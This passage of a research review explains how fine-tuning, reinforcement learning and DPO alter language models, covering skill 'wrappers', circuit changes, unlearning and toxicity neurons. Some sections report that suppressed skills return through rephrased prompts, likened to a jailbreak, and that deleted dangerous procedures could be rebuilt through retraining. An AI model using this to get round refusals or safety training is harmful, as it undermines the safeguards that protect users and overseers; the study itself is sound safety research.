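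The grammar-trained models did not always take the shortcut. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were about b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with the pattern. When 30% were about b, it learned to count b properly if some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

### Finding the old count again

A model that has taken the shortcut tends to give wrong answers when a prompt asks it to count a. To test whether it could still do so, Jain and colleagues first looked for neurons whose removal would improve its answers. They multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, and set the neurons with the largest products to zero. In models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy at counting b fell. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised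 accuracy at counting a by over 60%. This is good evidence that the wrapper was localised in a few neurons, but it does not show where the counting skill is, which could be spread over any of the remaining neurons.

They also trained a linear probe on the output of each of the model's six layers. They tested the probes on strings without the pattern, so a probe could not succeed by reading the count of b and subtracting one. In most conditions the probes read the count of a about as well as in the original model. The probes did worse only when the old skill was weakly relevant and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested.

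Jain and colleagues then tested how quickly the fine-tuned models could relearn to count a, a method they call reverse fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a model to count a after pretraining it to count b. The comparison model needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The fine-tuned models recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant to the task they had been fine-tuned on, which is a large head start. When it was only weakly relevant, they took about 3,000 steps, so the head start was fairly modest.

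Trying harder to suppress the skill made little difference. A model trained to give the count of b whenever the prompt asked for the count of a relearned the right answer about as quickly as the other models.

A different prompt could also bring the skill back without retraining. In one version, three tokens all meant "count". During pretraining, one of them appeared with every letter and the other two only with a. Jain and colleagues then used the first token to fine-tune the model to count b. Afterwards the model failed to count a when prompted with that token, but counted a perfectly when prompted with either of the others, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining. This is a miniature version of a jailbreak, in which a user gets round a refusal by rephrasing the request.

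### Stories without plot twists

Jain and colleagues ran similar tests on models that write English. They trained 91-million-parameter transformers on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Labels in the prompts let a user request features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist.

The researchers tried to train the models to stop writing twists in three ways. The mildest removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data. Another also replaced the "foreshadowing" label with the "twist" label. The third added the "twist" label to stories that had no twist, which taught the model to ignore requests for one. As a control, they pretrained a model on data without twists and then taught it to write them. They used a classifier that was right 92% of the time to check whether each new story had a twist.

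The fairest comparison is between the control and two models from the third method, because all three started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%. The models trained only on filtered data also relearned quickly, but they had less to relearn because they still put twists in 44% or 69% of their stories after fine-tuning.

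These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

Probes on the fine-tuned models' activations could also still detect whether a story contained a twist, almost as well as before fine-tuning. But recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so this shows only that one necessary part of the skill survived.

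### Where the wrapper account is weaker

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For the grammar-trained models, Jain and colleagues used rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice. For the compiled models, they also tried much higher rates. After fine-tuning at a medium rate, very gentle retraining brought back the ability to count occurrences of "a". After fine-tuning at the highest rate, they could not restore the ability. Training can therefore destroy a skill, at least in a model of this unusual kind.

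The shortcut also depended on how consistently the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern. The researchers fine-tuned the compiled model at a medium rate and measured how well it counted *b* in strings without the pattern. Accuracy was 0.2% when every fine-tuning string followed the pattern, 39.3% when one in ten broke it, and 97.0% when one in five did. The compiled program could count only *a*, so fine-tuning had given the model a new skill. Removing a single weight brought back the old count only in models that had trained on strings with the pattern. A small, removable wrapper is therefore most likely when an old skill almost solves the new task and the training data contains few cases where that skill fails.

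Fast relearning also does not show where a skill lies, since retraining can change every weight in the model. A head start could come from an intact circuit for counting a, from machinery that counting a and counting b share, or from many small traces across the network. The comparison with a model that could already count b controls for some of the shared machinery, but it does not locate the rest. Relearning speed also does not reliably show how much of the network has to change. With a weakly relevant skill, removing 5 to 15 neurons could restore the old count, yet retraining took about 3,000 steps.

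### Combining two old skills

Jain and colleagues mostly chose tasks that an old skill could nearly solve, so training put little pressure on their models to develop anything more complex. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model tasks that required two skills at once. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by collapsing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each function's output from only the function's name and the input string. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on nested pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

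Training on pairs of functions also improved the model's accuracy on deeper nesting, from 5% to around 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left it near zero on three or more nested functions.

The training method also mattered. With the same training pairs, reinforcement learning reached 64% on new pairs and 27% on three functions. Rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as in SFT, reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions.

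Part of what the model learned from nested string functions carried over to Countdown, a task in which it has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning to the string functions only. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was 35%, compared with about 17% without the reinforcement learning. A model that had the same string training but had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

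Reinforcement learning may only have made Llama use an ability to nest functions that it already had. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers on three nested functions ignored the nesting, perhaps because the first training stage used only single functions. Yuan and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing the models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If reinforcement learning only made existing good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up as k grows. It did on one or two functions, but on five the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did more than make existing good answers more frequent on the harder problems, though the result doesn't rule out a general ability to nest functions that the model rarely used.

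### New shortcuts in a model with known pretraining

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that a model pretrained on a huge corpus may already have learned patterns of composition. They therefore trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial rewriting system with 20 symbols. If b can expand into dff, for example, then dff can contract back to b. The pretraining data contained only chains of such single steps. In reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to contract it to a particular symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the solution in single steps was too long to fit.

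The pretrained model solved none of 32 problems from the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can rewrite bae directly as a. These merged steps became more common from about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500. By the end, most of them were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

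However, these problems are hard because of the token limit. The pretrained model knew the single steps, so it might have solved many of the problems with a higher limit. Reinforcement learning added a shorter procedure, which made them solvable within the existing limit.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify Boolean circuits by removing one logic gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved problems beyond its token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The merged steps worked with new variable names, so the model had not simply memorised particular strings. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that no earlier stage had demonstrated or required.

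Their analysis also suggests why rejection fine-tuning did worse. They and Yuan and colleagues both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose n out of G answers succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then makes this step more or less likely roughly in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

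Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one of those 4 and in 6 of the 12 failures. The rewrite's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on all the successful answers, including the one with the invalid rewrite. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many new shortcuts, but most were invalid.

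### Training has to require the combination

Training on single functions has also failed outside string puzzles. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped little or not at all with sequences, while training on sequences also preserved or improved performance on single operations. This asymmetry appeared in Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, and was strongest when the model had to follow several branches of a calculation and merge the results. On those problems, the performance of models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew longer.

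Results on mathematics problems are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a model with 30 billion parameters also improved.

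Models trained on combinations of skills can still struggle with some combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle problems with more numbers than those in training and expressions with new structures. But the models struggled more with expressions that nested most of the operations on the right-hand side than with other expressions of the same depth.

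### Pretraining has to supply the parts

Reinforcement learning can build only on attempts that a model already makes, so its results should depend on pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured this dependence in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

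On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, regardless of which problems were used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, did not bring comparable gains. Some earlier studies may have found no new abilities after reinforcement learning because they tested full-size models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining had already covered well.

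Zhang and colleagues also varied how often pretraining included a second setting, for example a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining examples in this setting were always easy, with only two operations. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer to the second setting, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

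The arrangement of the parts in pretraining also matters, so having seen them may not be enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets in which contractions were about equally common. The model later learned to merge contractions if they had tended to follow one another in pretraining, but merged steps did not develop in the same way if the contractions had been more scattered.

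### Choosing among old strategies

Some controlled experiments found nothing new. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught one group of models to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three groups were about 80% accurate overall.

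They then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. Models that could use only one strategy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), and none developed the other. Models that could use both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. Reinforcement learning also made each strategy more reliable. This resembles another possibility Jain and colleagues considered, that fine-tuning amplifies a capability the model already has.

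The runs may have been too short for a new strategy to appear. They lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas merged rewrites began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations in the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. The two set-ups differ too much to compare steps directly. In any case, the new skills in the other experiments were also built from existing parts. None of these studies shows reinforcement learning creating a basic skill from nothing, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether it could.

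Even if a developer completely deleted a dangerous procedure, someone else could rebuild it through reinforcement learning if the model kept the component skills and sometimes combined them correctly. Removing a component skill could prevent this, as results from the model without basic Countdown skills suggest, but many harmless skills also need components such as arithmetic.

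## Circuits before and after supervised fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues could recognise a wrapper because they had chosen their small models' skills in advance. In a full-size model, researchers first have to find the circuit behind a skill and then check what fine-tuning did to it. Two groups tried this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that fine-tuned models still relied on the base model's circuit. The other found that circuits changed so much during fine-tuning that the original circuit was a poor guide to which weights to train.

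### Finding the circuit that tracks boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, in this case keeping track of which object is in which box. Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The right next word is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. The question reverses the order of object and box used in the descriptions, so the model can't answer by continuing a phrase it has already seen.

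They started with Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, and used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one component to another. For each prompt they wrote a noise version with different objects, labels and question. They then ran the original prompt but replaced the signal on one path with its value from the noise version, and scored the path as

(p_patch − p_org) / p_org

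where p_org is the normal probability of the right answer and p_patch is its probability after the replacement. A strongly negative score means that the path mattered.

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the attention heads that had the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads that most affected those, until they had four groups. The scores rank heads but don't set a cutoff. They kept 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. The 72 include a few heads more than once because they act at several tokens. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads. The researchers left every MLP running, so the circuit describes only how the model moves information between tokens.

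To find out what information the heads pass on, the researchers copied activations between prompts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the answer to one prompt is the third object in its list, and the answer to another is the first object in its list. When the researchers copied the activations of certain heads from the first run into the second, the model tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. These heads therefore carry the object's position rather than its name or the letter on its box. "Position detector" heads find the object's position, "position transmitter" heads carry it to the end of the prompt, and "value fetcher" heads use it to look up the object. The fourth group appears to collect information about each part of the list, but its role is less clear.

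### The same heads in fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and measured how often the model still gave the right answer.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
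| Goat-7B | arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | the same arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about 1% or less. The old circuit therefore still works in all three models, and in the two arithmetic models it scores higher than the full Llama-7B. Its heads also have the same roles as before. But arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points and the old circuit's by only 6 or 7, so more than half of the gain depends on heads outside that circuit.

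The researchers also searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch and found one of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as roughly containing the Llama-7B circuit, but each includes only 54 of its 72 heads. The new circuits are larger partly because the researchers started from 200 candidate heads in the arithmetic models and 90 in Llama-7B.

Some of the added heads may have been useful before arithmetic training, so part of the improvement may already have been available in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's 175-head circuit inside the original Llama-7B, it scored 77%, compared with 66% for the whole model. They suspect that some of the heads they had switched off normally make the right answer less likely. However, FLoat's circuit scored only 69% in Llama-7B, so the evidence is uneven.

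### Copying the improvement into the base model

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave the same prompt to a fine-tuned model and to Llama-7B, then copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the value fetchers raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and copying those of the position transmitters also helped substantially. The method could easily have failed, because the two models might have come to represent the same information in different ways.

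This result shows that the better representations are compatible with the old model, but it only partly locates the change. The value fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arose earlier. Finding which weights produced the improvement would require copying the weights themselves.

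*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 on indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, such as "John" after "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave the milk to". Fine-tuning on this task strengthened the existing circuit and added components that copied its mechanisms, but introduced no new mechanism, even with longer training. It also strengthened heads that make the right answer less likely. These results look more like the third possibility that Jain and colleagues considered, in which fine-tuning amplifies a relevant capability, than like a wrapper.

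### Tasks the model cannot yet do

GPT-2 gets about 98% of these sentences right before fine-tuning, which leaves little for a new circuit to improve. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose mathematical tasks that models did badly on at first, such as addition and finding the least common multiple. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and looked for the circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it.

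They treated a circuit as a network of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges), and kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect. They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of the number in the original circuit. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, so fine-tuning mostly kept the same components but changed the connections between them. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

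The circuits reproduced most of the models' performance both before and after training. But a circuit that reproduces a model's poor arithmetic doesn't have to contain an early form of the later skill, so the shared nodes are weaker evidence of a preserved skill than the shared heads in the box experiment. Wang and colleagues also used the edge counts to give higher-rank LoRA updates to the layers whose edges had changed most. This improved accuracy by 2.46% on average over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

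### Measuring how far a circuit moves

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in much finer steps. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on five tasks, including arithmetic, Boolean logic and judging the sentiment of film reviews, while also training the models to keep their answers to a set of general science questions. They ran ten passes through the data and examined the circuits 20 times in each pass. Each circuit component is a single weight matrix, smaller than a whole attention head, such as the one a head uses to select which tokens to read.

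They measure the effect I of a connection by replacing the signal on it and recording how much the output changes. Circuit Distance is the total change in these effects between two sets of weights, θ and θ′:

CD = Σ |I_θ(i→j) − I_θ′(i→j)|

where i→j is the connection from component i to component j and the sum covers every connection. They also rescale the result so that tasks are comparable. Circuit Stability, despite its name, does not measure change over time. It is the average rank correlation between two circuits found in the same model from two random samples of the task's data. High stability means that different examples of a task lead to much the same ranking of connections, which they take as a sign that the model has settled on a mechanism.

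Attention circuits moved much more than MLP circuits. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, the distance was 1.67 for attention and 0.67 for the MLPs (in units of 0.00001), and the MLP circuits were also more stable. The exception was choosing the right pronoun for a name, where the MLPs moved slightly more (0.95 against 0.89).

Part of the gap between attention and MLPs may arise because Circuit Distance adds up changes without dividing by the number of connections, and there are far more attention matrices than MLP matrices. Comparing the same component across tasks avoids this problem. Attention changed by 1.54 to 1.65 when Chen and colleagues trained the model on two pattern-based skills, continuing repeated text and reversing lists, and by 1.15 to 1.20 when they trained it on two sets of factual questions. The MLPs also changed more for the skills than for the facts. The evidence that skills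 change circuits more than facts do is therefore stronger than the evidence that skills change only attention.

Circuits changed less when the model was already good at a task, but they still changed when the training set contained only questions it already answered correctly. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 3 to 7 percentage points during training, so some of the change may have been damage. Using more data made little difference to the size of the change. Attention changed by 1.57 with 500 examples of the sentences about John and Mary, and by 1.50 with 100,000.

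### Training only the located components

Many researchers use circuits to decide what to train. They locate the components that matter for a task and fine-tune only those, hoping the model will learn the task without losing other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B. They compared training the whole model with training 800 components located in the base model (about a fifth of the total) and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs.

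Training the 800 located components gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training 800 random ones. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for both selection methods. They report that choosing located components began to help at around 3,000 to 3,500 components, but by then they were training nearly 80% of the model.

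They argue that location seemed useful in earlier work because researchers mostly tested it on factual knowledge, where circuits move less. To check this, they made the model unlearn either hazardous biology from WMDP or the skill of continuing repeated text, which depends mainly on attention. The forgetting score is one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and the retention score is accuracy on the science questions.

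| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Repeated text: forgetting | Repeated text: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Choosing components by locating them, rather than at random, improved forgetting by 0.020 for biology and 0.003 for repeated text. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. The biology questions have four options, so a model that guesses would score 0.75 for forgetting, which limits how much any method can outperform the others. These scores also don't measure how durable the forgetting is. When Guo and colleagues compared ways of locating sports facts, the largest differences appeared after retraining or when they changed the question format.

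Chen and colleagues then tried a selection method that can't be used in practice. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the important components in the fine-tuned model, then went back to the base model and trained only those components. This clearly improved performance on both arithmetic and the retained task. Circuits can therefore help guide training, but the useful circuit is the one present after fine-tuning.

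### Why both findings can be right

Prakash and colleagues test whether the circuit from the original model can still perform the task in the fine-tuned model, while Chen and colleagues use Circuit Distance to measure how much the causal effect of each connection has changed. The results can differ because Circuit Distance rises when a connection becomes stronger, even if the circuit still consists of the same connections.

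Suppose a circuit has two connections, each with an effect of 1. If fine-tuning doubles both effects, the Circuit Distance is 2, but the old circuit is intact and works better. If fine-tuning instead removes one connection and creates another elsewhere with an effect of 1, the distance is also 2, but half of the old circuit is gone. Circuit Distance alone cannot distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues often describe a large distance as components migrating, but some of it could come from the amplification that Prakash and colleagues found.

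The test used by Prakash and colleagues keeps all the MLPs running and treats each head as a whole, so it could miss a good deal of rewiring inside them. It also misses cases where the circuit remains sufficient for most of the old performance but the new performance comes to depend on other heads, as happened in Goat and FLoat.

Another difference is that Goat and FLoat learned arithmetic and got better at tracking boxes as a side effect, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly trained their models on the task whose circuit they were following. It therefore seems likely that when a model can already do the task, fine-tuning usually keeps much of the existing circuit but changes the strength of its connections and adds components. When the model starts out bad at the task, the base model's circuit is a worse guide to the fine-tuned model's circuit.

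The box experiment is some evidence that a circuit found in a base model will still operate after fine-tuning. It is much less helpful for deciding which weights to freeze, because the components that matter after training may not be important beforehand.

### Predicting the circuit before training

Three of the researchers behind this work later tried to estimate the circuit after fine-tuning without carrying out the whole of it. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start with a very light round of training, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate. This gives a small weight update Δθ, which shows the direction in which training pulls the model. They then project the effect of each component further along that direction:

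E_after ≈ E_now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is the component's estimated effect on the output, S is how quickly that effect changes as the weights change, and K sets how far to project. The formula averages the rates of change at the start and at the projected end, then multiplies that average by the distance between those two points. Nobody knows the right K in advance, so the method averages the results over ten random values from a range that depends on the task.

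They used the predictions in two methods. The first trained only the 20% of individual weights with the highest predicted importance. The second used LoRA throughout the model but gave higher ranks to the matrices predicted to matter more. Their main tests were on Mistral-7B.

| Basis for choosing what to train | Logic, single weights | Arithmetic, single weights | Arithmetic, LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
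| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Base model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after light training | 92.8% | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted final model | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Looking ahead clearly helped, but much of the benefit came from the light training alone. With LoRA, the full prediction added almost nothing on these arithmetic problems. It mattered more on harder ones, with up to seven digits or six steps, where the simpler method's performance dropped steeply. The results also qualify the earlier conclusion about random choice, because components located in the base model outperformed random ones by 7 to 12 percentage points on arithmetic, though not on logic.

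The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less convincing. Training all the weights reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, which suggests that the settings did not suit it, so the size of the improvement over full fine-tuning is probably a poor guide to what a well-tuned run would achieve. The comparisons between selection methods are more informative. Most of the tasks also required single-token answers, and Chen, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that current methods do not extend easily to the long answers that instruction-tuned models write.

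### Freezing the rest does not isolate a skill

Even a perfect prediction of the important weights would not confine a skill to them if, because of superposition, they also carry unrelated features. In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, the same three researchers split the disturbance that fine-tuning causes on an unrelated input into two sums:

Δh = Σ_task ΔWᵢh₀ + Σ_rest ΔWⱼh₀

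where h₀ is the original activation, Δh is the change in it, and the sums cover the weights important for the task and all the others. Freezing the other weights sets the second sum to zero, which explains why it protects unrelated abilities. The first sum remains, because the task's own weights also respond to unrelated inputs.

This may also explain why random selection did so well. Freezing any large group of weights removes part of the disturbance, even if it is not the ideal group. But the argument relies on an idealised model in which each feature has its own virtual weights.

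The theory also suggests why narrow training data can damage a model. If two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, the model can save space by merging them into one direction. This doesn't hurt performance on the new task, but it causes errors on ordinary text that contains only one of them. The researchers therefore propose AEGIS, a training penalty that limits how far activations drift towards wrong answers on general text, instead of choosing which weights to freeze. They report that it beat the other approaches they tested on both new tasks and general abilities, and that it used about 1.3 times as much computation as standard fine-tuning.

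### Do late layers change more because of the model or the gradients?

A simpler way to choose what to train is by depth. Developers often freeze the early layers or put LoRA modules only in the late ones, assuming that fine-tuning mostly changes the late layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this assumption in 240 training runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

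Billa recorded each model's activations on 290 fixed inputs, at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. The measure of change ignores rotations of the whole set of activations, so re-expressing the same information along different axes does not count as change. Billa then fitted a straight line to the change across the seven depths. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 ordinary training runs in the main analysis, meaning that change tended to grow towards the output.

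This need not mean that the late layers are the natural place for new behaviour, because they tend to get larger updates anyway. Training computes the error at the output and passes it backwards through the network as gradients, which determine how each weight changes, and the late layers are closer to the error. To remove this difference, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer changed by the same fraction of its size, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = 0.001, without changing the update's direction.

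The result depended on the model. With ordinary next-token training, the slope in GPT-2 rose from 0.51 to 0.61 under this control, so larger late updates could not explain it. In Pythia-160m, the slope fell from 0.13 to zero. The two models differ in design, since GPT-2 passes the output of attention into the MLP in each layer, while in Pythia both receive the same input. But design alone does not explain the different results, because the larger Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.27 under the control. With training objectives that compare whole texts instead of predicting tokens, the slope stayed positive in only two of eight cases across the four models of this kind that Billa tested.

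Late-layer change therefore comes partly from how gradients flow and partly from the model itself, in proportions that vary with design, size and training objective. Even a slope that remains after the control does not prove that the late layers learned more, because each layer adds to the residual stream and activations near the output also carry the changes made by all earlier layers. Billa trained on Wikipedia text and did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so developers who freeze early layers when building an assistant would need to run the control on their own model and data.

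## Preference training against toxic and unsafe answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference learning gives a model answers to avoid as well as answers to imitate, so developers use it to discourage insults, slurs and help with dangerous requests. Researchers have studied how DPO affects toxic language at the level of individual neurons. They agree that the model keeps the ability to produce toxic language and that training changes most of the model very slightly, but they disagree about how the small changes add up. The evidence on refusing harmful requests is harder to reconcile, because one group found small regions that safety depends on and another found no directions reserved for safety.

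### The DPO loss

Each training example for DPO has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log (π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ) ]

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO began. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely. The second measures the same change for the rejected answer, and the loss subtracts it from the first. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and −log turns a number close to 1 into a loss close to zero. E averages over all the pairs.

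At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. The value inside σ is then 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. If β were 1, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.223. The smaller β is, the further the model must therefore move from the reference to reach the same loss.

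The loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each answer. Deleting the knowledge behind a rejected answer would lower the loss, but so would any other change to the weights that makes the answer less likely.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. They began by looking for the parts of the untrained-for-safety model that produce toxic text. Each of its 24 layers has an MLP with 4,096 neurons, and the MLP's output is a sum over them:

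MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x)

The vector x comes from the residual stream, kᵢ holds the neuron's input weights, and φ is the non-linear function. The neuron's activation mᵢ sets how much of its output weight vector vᵢ the MLP adds to the residual stream.

To find a direction that represents toxicity, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to separate toxic from harmless comments in a dataset of 561,808 online comments. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back from training. They then selected the 128 of the model's 98,304 output vectors that were closest in direction to the probe.

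Comparing a neuron's output vector with the token vectors shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 19 promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", so the neurons seem to cover different kinds of abuse.

To check that these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues gave it 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and used an automatic classifier to score the continuations for toxicity. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's output vector from the last layer's activations lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. These interventions show that the directions affect the output, but not how much of the model's usual toxicity comes from these 128 neurons.

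### Small changes that keep the neurons quiet

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. They generated the preferred continuations normally and the rejected ones by steering the model towards toxicity with the same probe. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

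The toxic neurons were still there after DPO. Their input weights and output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), as did every other set of parameters the researchers compared. Cosine similarity doesn't show how sparse the DPO updates were, meaning how many individual weights changed.

The toxic neurons activated less strongly after DPO. A neuron activates strongly when the vector entering its layer points in a similar direction to its input weights. DPO had shifted all the vectors entering the later layers in a fairly consistent direction, away from the region that activates the toxic neurons.

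Lee and colleagues traced the shift to earlier MLPs, where most of the output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. These changes still contribute to the shift because GPT-2's non-linear function gives neurons a slightly negative activation when they are mostly inactive. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training changes its output vector by −d, the change adds 0.1d to the residual stream. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, so many such contributions can add up to a noticeable shift even though no single neuron has changed much.

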